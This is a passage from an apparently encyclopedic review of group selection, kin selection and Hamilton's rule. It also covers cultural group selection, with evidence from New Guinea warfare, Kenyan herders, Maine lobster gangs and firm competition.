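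More random splitting raised the level of cooperation in the simulations, and stronger selection within groups lowered it. The effect of splitting is large enough that two populations with the same group size, number of groups and migration could have quite different outcomes depending on how their groups divide, which the rule 1 + *n*/*m* leaves out.

Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli (2021), in *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, found that selection favours ways of splitting groups that keep cooperating species together. Groups needn't exist at the start. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, altruists who share a benefit with those nearby gather into colonies that split by themselves.

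### When groups compete with their neighbours

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a new group can replace any other group, but real groups mostly compete with their neighbours. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen compared the two cases by placing *m* groups of *n* individuals on a ring. Groups with more cooperators reproduce more often, and neighbouring groups sometimes exchange members. In the local version, a new group replaces one of its parent's neighbours. In the global version, it can replace any group, and the groups in between shift along to make room.

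Let *r*ₛ be the relatedness between two members of the same group and *r*₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. With many groups, the two thresholds for *b*/*c* differ mainly in their denominators:

- global competition: 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*ₛ
- local competition: 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*ₛ − *nr*₁

If *n* = 10, *r*ₛ = 0.5 and *r*₁ = 0.3, the denominators are 5.5 and 2.5, so local competition more than doubles the benefit that cooperation needs. This is because new groups settle near their parents, so a successful cooperative group mostly pushes out other cooperative groups. Local competition also raises *r*ₛ somewhat, which helps cooperators, but Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that the threshold is still higher under local competition whenever there are more than three groups.

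The gap disappears if nobody migrates. All groups are then uniform nearly all the time, and only contests between neighboring cooperative and selfish groups change the population. The cooperative group has the same advantage in those contests as it would against a distant group, so the rule 1 + *n*/*m* should still hold under local competition as long as migration is negligible.

With moderate migration the gap can be large, and it affects more than this rule. Researchers usually estimate how much benefit cooperation needs to evolve by measuring F_ST, and this method assumes that all groups compete equally. If competition is partly local, these estimates are too favourable to group selection. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that it will be hard to find out how local the competition is.

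### When groups also face a dilemma

Ispolatov and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their 2026 model, cooperation requires selection among neighbouring groups, while selection across the whole population is optional. The results differ because a group with more cooperators does better in the models above, whereas groups in the 2026 model also play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperating then leaves a group worse off and benefits the groups beside it. For example, a village might clear a canal that its neighbours also use. Cooperation is therefore a disadvantage both for individuals within a group and for groups among their neighbours.

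They simulated 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals on a ring, with a benefit of 2.5 and a cost of 1. Individuals could cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. When a group split, one daughter group stayed in place and the other replaced a neighbour. If it replaced a random neighbour, cooperation collapsed, even when there was no selection within groups. If it replaced the worse-performing neighbour, some cooperation survived.

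A simplified case shows why. A block of uniformly cooperative groups sits next to a block of uniformly selfish ones. Each group receives half of 2.5 for every cooperative neighbour, and each cooperative group loses 1.

| Group | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperative, inside its block | 1.5 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 |
| Selfish, at the border | 1.25 |
| Selfish, inside its block | 0 |

Suppose the group that splits is chosen at random. If the cooperative group at the border splits, its worse neighbour is the selfish one (a payoff of 1.25 against 1.5), so the cooperative block grows. If the selfish group at the border splits, its worse neighbour is the selfish group behind it (0 against 0.25), so nothing changes. The cooperative block can therefore only expand whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost, which is also the condition for cooperation among individuals on a ring.

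If the most successful groups in the whole population split more often, the selfish border group gets more chances to split than the cooperative one beside it, but it still wastes them on other selfish groups. In the full simulations, favouring successful groups helped only when selection within groups was fairly strong and splitting wasn't very random, and then only up to a point. In a different version, where a group died and its better neighbour replaced it, cooperation was highest when the dying group was chosen at random.

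The result also held on a grid of 50 by 50 groups with a benefit of 4.5. The average level of cooperation settled at 0.59, or at 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong.

Together, the two papers imply that local competition hurts cooperation when cooperation benefits only one's own group, but can rescue it when the benefit spills over to other groups. Who replaces whom matters as much for groups as for individuals on a network.

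### Fog's simulations

Agner Fog, who began simulating group selection in the late 1980s, thinks much of this mathematics is irrelevant. In *Simulation of group selection models*, Fog (2026) criticises recent models for unrealistic assumptions made to suit particular mathematical methods. He singles out game-theory models and Moran models, in which a death balances each birth, and Traulsen and Nowak's model is of both kinds.

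In *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, Fog instead simulated about eight mechanisms in more detail, varying the parameters to find where altruism takes over, disappears, or coexists with selfishness. The mechanisms include the haystack model, groups that die out less often when they have more altruists, and groups that punish selfish members. In another, which he calls the "outsider exclusion model", a gene makes members keep strangers out of the group. Once that gene has become common by chance, altruism spreads, but mainly where outsiders are already excluded, as one would expect from the term *μ* in Nowak's rule.

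Fog's newest model adds the fighting that Traulsen and Nowak left out. Groups hold territories, and altruists are willing to fight for theirs while egoists aren't. Larger groups with more altruists take land from their neighbours. More land feeds more members, and a group that grows too large splits into two, which may by chance have different shares of altruists. Altruism can spread from a single group to the whole population, but Fog had to use parameter values he considers unrealistic to show this.

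He concludes that genetic group selection can overcome individual selection only under very restrictive conditions. Eusocial insects, some parasites and a few other species meet them, but early humans probably didn't.

The breadth of these simulations is useful because it shows how the conclusions change with the parameters. But Fog's conclusion about humans depends on which values are realistic for groups that vanished long ago, and he goes too far when he writes that all quantitative models support it. Bowles's model of early human groups doesn't. Fog's conclusion also covers only genes. He thinks human altruism needed cultural mechanisms as well, such as norms, reputation, punishment and leadership.

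## Whether group selection and kin selection are the same process

Nowak lists kin selection and group selection as separate mechanisms, yet his payoff table for group selection is his table for kin selection with *m*/(*m* + *n*) in place of the relatedness *r*. Many biologists think such matches arise because kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, so anyone can translate a result about groups into a result about relatives. Others reply that the translation sometimes fails, and that even a perfect translation wouldn't show that the two descriptions give the same causes.

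### From the group condition to Hamilton's rule

Kin selection theorists usually work with inclusive fitness, which Hamilton introduced in 1964. It adds the effect of an individual's behaviour on its own number of offspring to the effects on other individuals' numbers of offspring, each multiplied by relatedness. For an altruist the total is *rb* − *c*, which is positive whenever Hamilton's rule is met. Relatedness here measures how much more likely two interacting individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random, so anything that brings altruists together raises it, whether or not they are family.

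The Price equation gave a condition about groups instead: F_ST/(1 − F_ST) must be greater than *L*/*G*. With Wilson's payoffs, *L* is *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1) and *G* is *b* − *c*. The rest is algebra:

1. Multiplying out gives F_ST(*b* − *c*) > (1 − F_ST)(*c* + *b*/(*n* − 1)).
2. The terms in F_ST × *c* cancel, which leaves F_ST × *b* > *c* + (1 − F_ST)*b*/(*n* − 1).
3. Collecting the terms in *b* gives *rb* > *c*, with *r* = (*n*F_ST − 1)/(*n* − 1).

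This *r* is the assortment from Wilson's example, about 0.35, and it averages zero in randomly formed groups.

The two methods also agree on how fast altruism spreads. These are the parts of *w̄*Δ*p* for Wilson's two groups:

| | Favours altruists | Favours selfish members | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group selection | 0.360 (between groups) | 0.168 (within groups) | 0.192 |
| Kin selection | 0.442 (*rb* × variance) | 0.250 (*c* × variance) | 0.192 |

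Dividing 0.192 by the average of 12 offspring gives the rise of 1.6 percentage points. The two methods split this rise differently because one compares individuals with their own group and the other measures each individual's effects on itself and on others. Contextual analysis splits the change in almost the same way as the kin selection method, but it counts an individual as part of its own surroundings.

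Martins and Nomura write that David Queller, Laurent Lehmann and others take such translations as evidence that the two theories are equivalent under specified conditions.

### Same prediction, different cause

Two models can make the same predictions but explain them differently. In Muir's experiment, a theorist could in principle calculate the change in the hens' genes from their relatedness and their effects on one another. But a breeder who wanted to repeat his success would need to know that Muir kept or rejected whole cages. Martins and Nomura therefore separate three claims that people often confuse: that two models are mathematically interchangeable, that they predict the same observations, and that they describe the same causes.

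The translation itself gets harder when a group's success doesn't rise in equal steps with its number of altruists. Suppose everyone leaves 10 offspring and being an altruist costs one of them. In groups where more than 90% are altruists, each member leaves another 10. Now take two populations of large groups, both half altruists:

- In one, half of the groups are 20% altruists and the other half are 80%.
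- In the other, 18% of the groups contain only altruists, 18% contain none, and the remaining 64% are evenly mixed.

Relatedness alone can't distinguish the two populations, because F_ST is 0.36 in both, and *r* is also 0.36 when groups are large. But in the population whose groups are 20% or 80% altruists, no group gets the bonus, and the altruists' share falls from 50% to 47.4%. In the other population it rises to 55.8%.

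A defender of inclusive fitness would reply that *b* and *c* are regression coefficients, fitted separately to each population, rather than fixed properties of the trait. Here the fitted *c* is 1 in both populations, while the fitted *b* is 0 where altruists decline and 10 where they spread. Hamilton's rule then gives the correct result for both, but only because *b* now depends on how the altruists are distributed.

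Models in which groups split and die raise the same problem, because the outcome can depend on the whole distribution of altruists among groups. In 2014 Matthijs van Veelen, Shishi Luo and Burton Simon published *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness*.

### The dispute in *Nature*

The best-known attack on inclusive fitness concerned eusocial animals, such as ants and termites, which live in colonies where some members give up reproducing and raise others' young. Kin selection had been the standard explanation for this behavior for decades. Woodford (2019) recalls in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that Edward O. Wilson, an ant specialist (not to be confused with David Sloan Wilson), had been one of its main proponents until he changed his mind.

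Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued in *The evolution of eusociality* that high relatedness is a consequence of eusociality, not its cause. In their account, eusociality starts with a nest that takes a lot of work to build, is worth defending and is close to food. Offspring stay there and work, which makes the colony a family. Biologists had once explained eusociality by the way sex is determined in ants, bees and wasps, where females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. This makes sisters related by 3/4 but mothers and daughters by only 1/2, which seemed to explain why females in these species raise sisters. The statistical association between this system and eusociality disappeared after biologists found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats without it.

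They also argued that the mathematics of inclusive fitness requires each individual's fitness to be a sum of separate effects from single actions, which isn't true of a job that needs several ants at once. Many models do produce a condition of the form "something" > *c*/*b*, but the "something" usually isn't relatedness. In a large network where everyone has four neighbours, for example, it is 1/4, whereas the pair approximation puts the relatedness of neighbours at 1/3. A theorist can get the right threshold by also counting the harm to everyone who competes with the neighbour receiving help, but the calculation is then no simpler than an ordinary one and gives the same answer. Nowak and colleagues called inclusive fitness "just another way of accounting", one that works in fewer cases.

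That complaint is weaker than they thought. Splitting the Price equation into within-group and between-group parts is also a way of accounting, and biologists find it useful because it shows where a trait gains and where it loses.

*Nature* printed five critiques and a response in March 2011, according to *Big dust-up about kin selection* (2011), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True by Jerry Coyne, who had signed one of the critiques. That critique, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), had 137 signatories. They argued that inclusive fitness theory does not require weak selection, pairwise interactions or additive effects, and that Nowak and his co-authors had confused the general theory with simplified models of particular cases. In their view, the theory is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection, and merely divides selection into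 effects on an individual's own offspring and effects on its relatives' offspring.

Their best evidence was that inclusive fitness theory predicts how parents divide their investment between sons and daughters when relatives compete or help. It explained up to 96% of the variation in sex ratios across species and up to 66% within species, compared with an average of 5.4% for studies in ecology and evolution generally. Comparing the theory's best cases with an average exaggerates its success, but the predictions are still impressive. They also pointed out that eusociality has evolved only in lineages where females mated with a single male, as one would expect if high relatedness helped to cause it.

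Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson replied that population genetics explains sex ratios without inclusive fitness, which they called "neither useful nor necessary". This is a weak answer to inclusive fitness theory's record of successful predictions, because a method that is unnecessary in principle can still have led researchers to the right experiments.

Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, re-examined the 2010 model and found its main new conclusions essentially false. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused them of distorting the model. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, where they left the question of exact mathematical equivalence to theoreticians and asked whether the dispute mattered for biology. They understood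 Nowak's side to be saying by then that relatedness does matter, but that other factors decide which species become eusocial when relatedness is uniformly high. They answered that this follows directly from Hamilton's rule, because if relatedness (*r*) is constant, only benefit (*b*) and cost (*c*) can make a difference.

### Many correct rules

Much of this dispute came from two ways of defining *b* and *c*. Some critics treated them as fixed amounts that a model states in advance, and then Hamilton's rule can fail. Defenders treated them as fitted coefficients, and then it can't. A paper by van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, explains why a rule that can't fail isn't necessarily the right one to use. The argument goes like this:

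1. Choose a formula for how an individual's fitness depends on its own type and its partner's. The formula must include a constant and a term proportional to the individual's own type. It may include any other terms.
2. Fit the formula to the population by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.
3. Put the fitted fitnesses into the Price equation in place of the real ones. The equation stays exactly true, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every term in the formula, including the individual's own type.
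4. Rearrange the equation into a rule for when the trait spreads. Each formula gives a different rule, and every one of these rules gives the right direction of change in every population.

The three simplest rules for a social trait are:

| What the formula includes | Cooperation spreads if |
|---|---|
| Own type only | 0 > *c* |
| Own type and partner's type | *rb* > *c* |
| Both types, plus an extra effect *d* when both cooperate | *rb* + *r*₂*d* > *c* |

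Here *r*₂ is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates, which rises as cooperators become more common. Queller proposed the version of the rule that includes *d* in 1985.

Suppose that helping costs 2 and gives the partner 2, that two cooperators who meet each gain a further 4, and that *r* is 1/4. Fitting all three formulas gives:

| Share of cooperators | Own type only | Hamilton's rule | Rule with *d* | Cooperators |
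|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | *c* = 0.2 | *b* = 3.04, *c* = 0.96 | *b* = 2, *d* = 4, *c* = 2 | decline |
| 50% | *c* = −1 | *b* = 4, *c* = 0 | *b* = 2, *d* = 4, *c* = 2 | spread |
| 90% | *c* = −2.2 | *b* = 4.96, *c* = −0.96 | *b* = 2, *d* = 4, *c* = 2 | spread |

All three rules are right in every row. Only the rule with *d* keeps the same costs and benefits throughout, and it also shows that cooperators spread once they exceed a sixth of the population. In the fitted version of Hamilton's rule, helping counts as a gain to the helper when cooperators make up 90% of the population.

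Van Veelen argues that in a good rule, the quantities we treat as constants should be constant. The rule 0 > *c* never gives the wrong direction of selection, but nobody studies altruism with it because it hides the effect on the partner. For the same reason, he argues, nobody should use *rb* > *c* when cooperators gain an extra benefit from each other. Including too many terms does little harm, since the coefficients of the unnecessary ones come out at about zero. Researchers can use ordinary statistical tests on real data to decide which terms they need.

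The same method works for the two populations with the 90% threshold. With an added term for living in a group above the threshold, the benefit is 10 and the cost 1 in both populations. The "relatedness" for this term is the difference between altruists' and selfish individuals' chances of living in such a group, which is 0 in one population and 0.36 in the other. Group effects can therefore be described in terms of relatedness, but each way in which the group's make-up matters needs its own kind of relatedness. Complicated group events could require many kinds, and describing the groups directly would then be easier.

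The journal *eLife* published the reviews alongside van Veelen's paper, which its editors called a "landmark". One reviewer thought the paper might help end the conflict, but doubted that field biologists could estimate so many extra quantities when they rarely estimate even *b*, *c* and *r*. Another largely agreed with the conclusions and objected mainly to the terminology, pointing out that users of the Price equation say they aren't doing statistical inference.

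The third reviewer called van Veelen's paper "not a convincing contribution", arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact and needs no extension. Van Veelen answered that he had repeatedly said so himself. He had generalised the range of formulas, not the range of populations to which the rule applies. The reviewer who had objected to the terminology rightly took his side on this, since the third review didn't address van Veelen's point that other rules are equally exact.

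A 2014 review covered 12 studies that set out to test whether Hamilton's rule holds. If *b* and *c* are regression coefficients, the rule holds for any data, so van Veelen thinks field researchers should instead ask which version of it fits which behaviour.

### "Folk" inclusive fitness

Other critics argue that biologists have been calculating inclusive fitness wrongly. Hamilton wrote that one must first remove from an individual's fitness everything due to its neighbours. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions pointed out in 2019 that this seems to lead to absurd results. Imagine a species that breeds in pairs, where one partner can raise two offspring only if the other helps. Without the effects of help, the breeder's inclusive fitness is 0 and the helper's is 2*r*, which implies that every individual should be a helper. Fromhage and Jennions proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts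 all of an individual's own offspring, whoever helped, plus its effects on relatives.

In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reply that this misreads Hamilton. The calculation should remove only the ways in which an individual's neighbours differ from the population average. A breeder who switches to helping then loses 2 offspring and gains 2*r* through its partner, which is a net loss unless the two are clones.

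They also show that the folk version counts some offspring twice. Suppose full siblings help one another at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.5. The folk calculation credits an altruist with 0.75 for the help it receives from siblings who share the gene and another 0.75 for the help it gives. Subtracting the cost leaves 0.5, so altruism should spread. Hamilton's rule gives 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and altruism in fact declines. Fromhage and Jennions knew about the double counting and proposed asking how the total would change if only the actor behaved differently. Wild and West find that this correction removes the extra 0.75 and gives ordinary inclusive fitness.

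They are persuasive on this point, but less so on interactions where cooperators gain extra from each other. Apart from an adjustment for competition among neighbours, they subtract half of the extra gain from the cost and add half to the benefit. With the payoffs in the table above, that makes *c* = 0 and *b* = 4, the values in the 50% row. Their method assumes weak selection, under which the two types are about equally common in the long run, and determines which is slightly more common. So it can't show that cooperators decline when they make up less than a sixth of the population.

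Wild and West both signed the 2011 letter, in which they and the other signatories claimed that inclusive fitness is completely general. They now also defend it as a very useful approximation when effects don't simply add up, which is a more modest claim and easier to accept.

### How many biologists think they are the same

Of the 94 studies that Martins and Nomura reviewed, 68 discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent:

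| Position | Studies |
|---|---|
| It depends on the case or the assumptions | 39 |
| Mathematically equivalent, but different as explanations | 14 |
| Equivalent, without that qualification | 12 |
| Not equivalent | 3 |

Both extreme positions are therefore in the minority. Unqualified equivalence was more popular among studies mainly about why organisms look well designed (7 of 19) than among those mainly about how traits become more or less common (3 of 23). These numbers describe work on models of group selection and altruism, since the search required the word "model" or a variant in the title or keywords. It would have missed many studies of kin selection that never mention groups, whose authors might well hold different views.

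### What the choice changes for human groups

If altruistic bands of foragers won territory from selfish ones, calling this kin selection doesn't refute the claim that altruism spread through war. A critic would have to show that the bands were too alike, that altruism reduced altruists' own reproduction too much, or that it did too little to help bands win. The answers to these empirical questions are the same whether we call the process group selection or kin selection.

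But the choice of description does affect which measurements seem sufficient. Average relatedness is enough if each additional fighter improves a band's chances by the same amount. If a band wins only when nearly everyone fights, we also need to know how many bands reached that level, as the example with the 90% threshold shows. The group description makes it easier to notice that average relatedness is not enough in that case.

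For learned customs, relatedness has to refer to the custom rather than to genes. Two villagers with no recent common ancestor may be certain to follow the same marriage rule, while one villager's brother who moved away may follow a different one. Genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for the brothers and 0 for the villagers, would poorly predict how the rule spreads.

Some customs belong to a whole group. If a band divides all its meat equally, the rule reduces the cost of altruism for every member, including those who would prefer to keep their own catch. In the kin selection description, the rule appears only as a smaller *c*, whereas in the group description it is a difference between bands that may explain why one replaces another.

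## Competition between groups that differ in culture

Neighbouring peoples marry one another, trade and take in refugees, so their genes mix quickly, but their customs can stay different for much longer. In the earlier example, a group of cooperators and a group of defectors swap 5% of their members every generation. If the trait is genetic, F_ST falls from 1 to about 0.015 in twenty generations. If the trait is a custom, and nine out of ten newcomers adopt the custom of the group they join, F_ST is still about 0.67 after twenty generations.

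Cultural group selection is group selection on learned traits. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have developed much of the theory since the 1980s. A custom can outcompete others even if its followers have no more children than anyone else, as long as more people adopt it.

### How customs stay different

Suppose 70% of a village follows some custom. If each child copies a villager at random, about 70% of the children will follow it too. If children instead lean towards whatever most people do, which Boyd and Richerson call conformism, perhaps 80% will, and the village becomes more uniform. If most people in the next village follow a different custom, conformism makes that village more uniform in its own custom.

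Other processes also keep groups culturally different. Some customs benefit people only when others share them. For example, a trader who moves to a village with a different market day will find no customers if she keeps to her old one. When many people copy one admired person, that person's habits can become local custom by chance. Learners can use dialect to tell who belongs to their group and is worth copying. Outsiders find complicated institutions hard to copy because even the people who run them can't explain every part.

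Punishment can hold almost any norm in place. If everyone punishes those who break a rule, and the punishment is worse than the burden of obeying, people are better off obeying, whether the rule is a harmful food taboo or a duty to help clear the canal. Boyd and Richerson made this point in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Neighbouring groups can therefore settle on different rules through accidents of history, and competition between groups can then favour the more useful rules. Someone who cooperates under such a rule isn't an altruist in the sense used so far, because breaking it would leave them worse off.

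### Why punishing can be cheaper than cooperating

But punishing defectors takes effort, which people who cooperate without punishing avoid. Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson found a partial solution in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). Their model has defectors, contributors who help the group but never punish, and punishers who do both.

For example, in a group of 100, helping might lower a member's payoff by 1. Each punisher loses 0.02 for every defector in the group and lowers each defector's payoff by 0.03. Once there are 34 punishers, each defector loses 1.02 to punishment, which is more than the 1 saved by not helping.

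| Defectors in the group | Cost of helping | Extra cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Helping lowers an individual's payoff by the same amount however many others help, but punishing lowers it by almost nothing once defectors are rare, because there is hardly anyone to punish. Selection against punishers within a cooperative group is therefore very weak, and a small amount of competition between groups can outweigh it. In the simulations, groups sometimes came into conflict, and the group with more cooperators was more likely to win and replace the other. Cooperation lasted in much larger groups when there were punishers than when there were none.

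This is a better explanation of how punishment lasts than of how it starts. One punisher among 99 defectors loses 1.98 in payoff and changes nobody's behaviour. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, pointed out that people often join together to punish free-riders when they gain more than they lose by it, and showed that such coordinated punishment can spread from a few individuals.

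*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) describes a model in which groups with higher average payoffs tend to win conflicts with other groups. In this model, strengthening punishment does not always raise the population's average payoff in the long run.

### How much neighbouring groups differ

In a 2009 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. For culture, they used data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. The average F_ST between neighbours was about 0.08 for culture and about 0.005 for genes.

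In very large groups with Wilson's kind of payoffs, a costly trait spreads if F_ST is greater than *c*/*b*. A learned trait with an F_ST of 0.08 therefore needs a benefit more than 12.5 times its cost, while a genetic trait with an F_ST of 0.005 needs one more than 200 times its cost. This makes group selection far more plausible for learned traits, but 12.5 times is still a large benefit for a costly custom to provide. Punishment lowers the benefit required by reducing the net cost of following the custom, in some cases to zero.

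Later measurements are similar. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), the anthropologists Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew cite between-country values of 0.10 to 0.20. They contrast these with a genetic study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the largest F_ST was 0.002.

Conquest can widen the gap between cultural and genetic F_ST. If winners absorb the people they defeat, the newcomers bring their genes but learn the winners' customs. Bell and his co-authors, quoted in MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009), conclude that competition between groups can therefore act strongly on customs under conditions where it hardly acts on genes.

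These figures average over many beliefs, most of which probably have no effect on how well a group does. A high F_ST shows that there are differences for selection to act on, but not that any of them determines which groups win.

### How a group's norms spread

A group's norms can spread in four ways:

1. The group takes land from another group, whose members die, scatter or join the winners.
2. The group grows faster than others and splits into daughter groups that keep its norms. If its population grows half a percentage point faster each year than its neighbour's, it doubles in relative size in about 140 years.
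3. Members of less successful groups copy what it does.
4. People leave other groups to join it, and adopt its norms when they arrive.

Conquest and growth usually take generations, but they can spread norms that no outsider understands. Imitation can be much faster, but people have to notice the norm and connect it with the other group's success. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, give the example of fishing crews, which can see and copy a neighbour's radio antenna but can't see its bookkeeping. Good bookkeeping may therefore spread only because crews without it go out of business.

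Imitating another group's norm can also require coordination. Handley and Mathew imagine one group whose norm forbids stealing livestock from anyone who shares the norm, and another whose norm forbids stealing only from relatives. The first group will do better. But a member of the second can't adopt the better norm alone, because they would be breaking the local norm and would lose out. Either most of the second group has to change at once, or that person has to move.

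The channels of competition also differ in their genetic effects. In his review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Daniel Smith (2020) notes that when a badly run company fails, its employees find other jobs and probably have as many children as before. The failure selects against the company's way of working but not against its employees' genes. War sometimes kills the losers, but the winners often absorb them instead, in which case war also selects mainly among customs.

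### Groups that died out in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) asked how fast conquest could work in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* They went through ethnographers' accounts of warfare in New Guinea and counted how many groups had ceased to exist. The five sets of records that allowed an estimate were:

| People | Groups | Groups that died out | Years covered | Share lost per 25 years |
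|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mae Enga | 14 | 5 | 50 | 18% |
| Maring | 13 | 1 | 25 | 8% |
| Mendi | 9 | 3 | 50 | 17% |
| Fore and Usurufa | 8–24 | 1 | 10 | 10–31% |
| Tor | 26 | 4 | 40 | 10% |

Defeated groups mostly lost their members to other groups instead of being wiped out.

Suppose 10% of the groups without a useful custom die out each generation of 25 years, groups with the custom never die out, and the surviving groups replace the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. The custom then takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. If 18% die out each generation, it takes about 550 years. Soltis and his co-authors likewise concluded that a single custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

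Even that is optimistic, since it assumes that groups died out only because they lacked the custom. The records contain little evidence about why particular groups lost. They also cover only 14 extinctions, and two of the five rates each depend on a single extinction. But the study shows that groups in at least one part of the world died out often enough for this kind of selection to matter over a few centuries. It also rules out conquest as the explanation for any custom that spread within a generation or two.

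### Nine clans in Kenya

If competition between groups shapes norms, people should be most willing to help those who share their culture, because people who shared a culture won or lost together. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples in northern Kenya who compete for pasture and water and raid one another for livestock.

The researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about how people should behave, and used the answers to calculate F_ST for each pair of groups. Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone had the chance to help or harm a stranger. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan of the same people, or another people.

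F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans and territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between different peoples. People were less likely to approve of cooperating with strangers from culturally distant groups, and an increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance of approval. When Handley and Mathew calculated F_ST separately for five kinds of norm, norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, which fits the idea that much of the selection happened through war.

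Two features of the design weaken the result. Geographic distance had no significant effect, but its correlation with F_ST was 0.93, so the data can hardly separate the two. Handley and Mathew reply that the raiding norms predicted cooperation best and correlated least with distance (0.63). The analysis also gave nearly everyone who judged a story about another people the same F_ST, an average over all six pairs of peoples. Much of the effect is therefore a difference between how people treat their own ethnic group and how they treat outsiders, which several other theories also predict.

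The Rendille were an exception. They approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with other Rendille clans, although they are culturally closer to those clans. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on good relations with their stronger neighbours.

Cultural differences also don't always make groups hostile. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a review of friendly relations between groups, mentions neighbouring bonobo groups that prefer different prey but tolerate one another.

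### Lobster territories and firms

On the coast of Maine, a state licence gives someone the legal right to trap lobsters, but in practice they also need a harbour gang to accept them. These gangs usually have 8 to 50 boats and defend territories that have no legal standing. They warn intruders and then cut the intruders' trap lines, which is a crime and often leads to retaliation. All the members benefit from the territory, but those who defend it take these risks.

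Waring and Acheson reconstructed how this system developed. Before 1900, most people fished in summer from small boats without engines, close to land that they or their families owned. As the harbours became crowded, fishermen began to defend shared territories. In the 1920s, engines let them range further, which brought neighbouring gangs into conflict. Around 1960, fishermen from upper Muscongus Bay started setting traps at the mouth of the bay. After years of trap-cutting, they had turned other harbours' territory into a mixed fishing area. In the 1970s, four islands limited the number of traps each fisherman could set. The state legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on a limit, but in 1995 it created seven zones whose councils could set their own limits.

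In the bay, one fishing gang did gain at another's expense, but there is much less evidence that norms spread between gangs. Waring and Acheson found no direct evidence that gangs copied one another, though they consider it extremely likely. They also count punishment, membership rules and costly cooperation as signs of cultural group selection, but fishermen who talked to each other and wanted to protect their catch could have produced the same rules.

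In *The origins of human prosociality* (2018), Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele tested whether competition between firms makes people more trusting. They found that people in more competitive industries were more trusting, and that trust rose in American states where competition increased. Trust also rose when people moved to more competitive industries, and among participants in a laboratory game whose groups faced stronger competition.

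Handley and Mathew call this the most direct support for cultural group selection so far. Its advantage is that competition changed before people's attitudes did. But trust isn't the same as cooperation, and people in a laboratory can become more trusting without any group dying out or copying another. They may just realise that they now need their team-mates. Smith reviews other experiments in which how much people cooperated depended on whether they were competing within their group or against another one.

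### Is it natural selection?

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected the whole approach in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). In his view, natural selection acts on things that make many faithful copies of themselves, changes arise blindly, and success is the number of copies. When a ruler thinks of a better way to organise an army and his empire grows, the change is deliberate, and success is the empire's size and power, not the number of its descendants. Pinker thinks that calling this group selection adds nothing to ordinary history. He also argues that if selection between groups had shaped human nature, people would willingly sacrifice themselves for their group, as bees do. Armies have instead relied on conscription, pay, threats and loyalty to a few comrades.

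Supporters of cultural group selection reply that selection needs only lasting differences between groups that affect which groups do well. A rule that people planned can fail as easily as one that arose by accident. Some customs do persist for a long time. In 1995 Carmela Guglielmino and colleagues examined 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies and found that family and kinship customs closely followed language groups, as expected if they were inherited from a common ancestral society.

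The two sides disagree less about human motives than they seem to. Boyd now says the theory predicts that self-interest will maintain norms that benefit groups, not that people will be altruists. Pinker's argument is persuasive for individual empires, which are too few for "selection" to mean much, but weaker for places like New Guinea, where dozens of small groups formed, split and died out.

### Do people copy and punish as the theory requires?

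Smith accepts that cultural groups compete. He thinks the evidence is already irrefutable in some cases, such as farmers replacing hunter-gatherers. He objects to the mechanisms that are supposed to keep groups different, and he separates versions of the theory that critics often confuse. In one, people copy the majority blindly and sometimes pick up customs that harm them. In another, people follow norms and punish those who break them, so obeying is in their own interest. In a third, costly institutions survive because groups without them lose, whatever people's psychology.

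The evidence for the first version is weak. In economic games, people tend to copy those who earn the most, who are often the least cooperative, and few experiments find conformism in cooperative situations. What people say is right can also differ from what they do. The Mukogodo of Kenya, for example, say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

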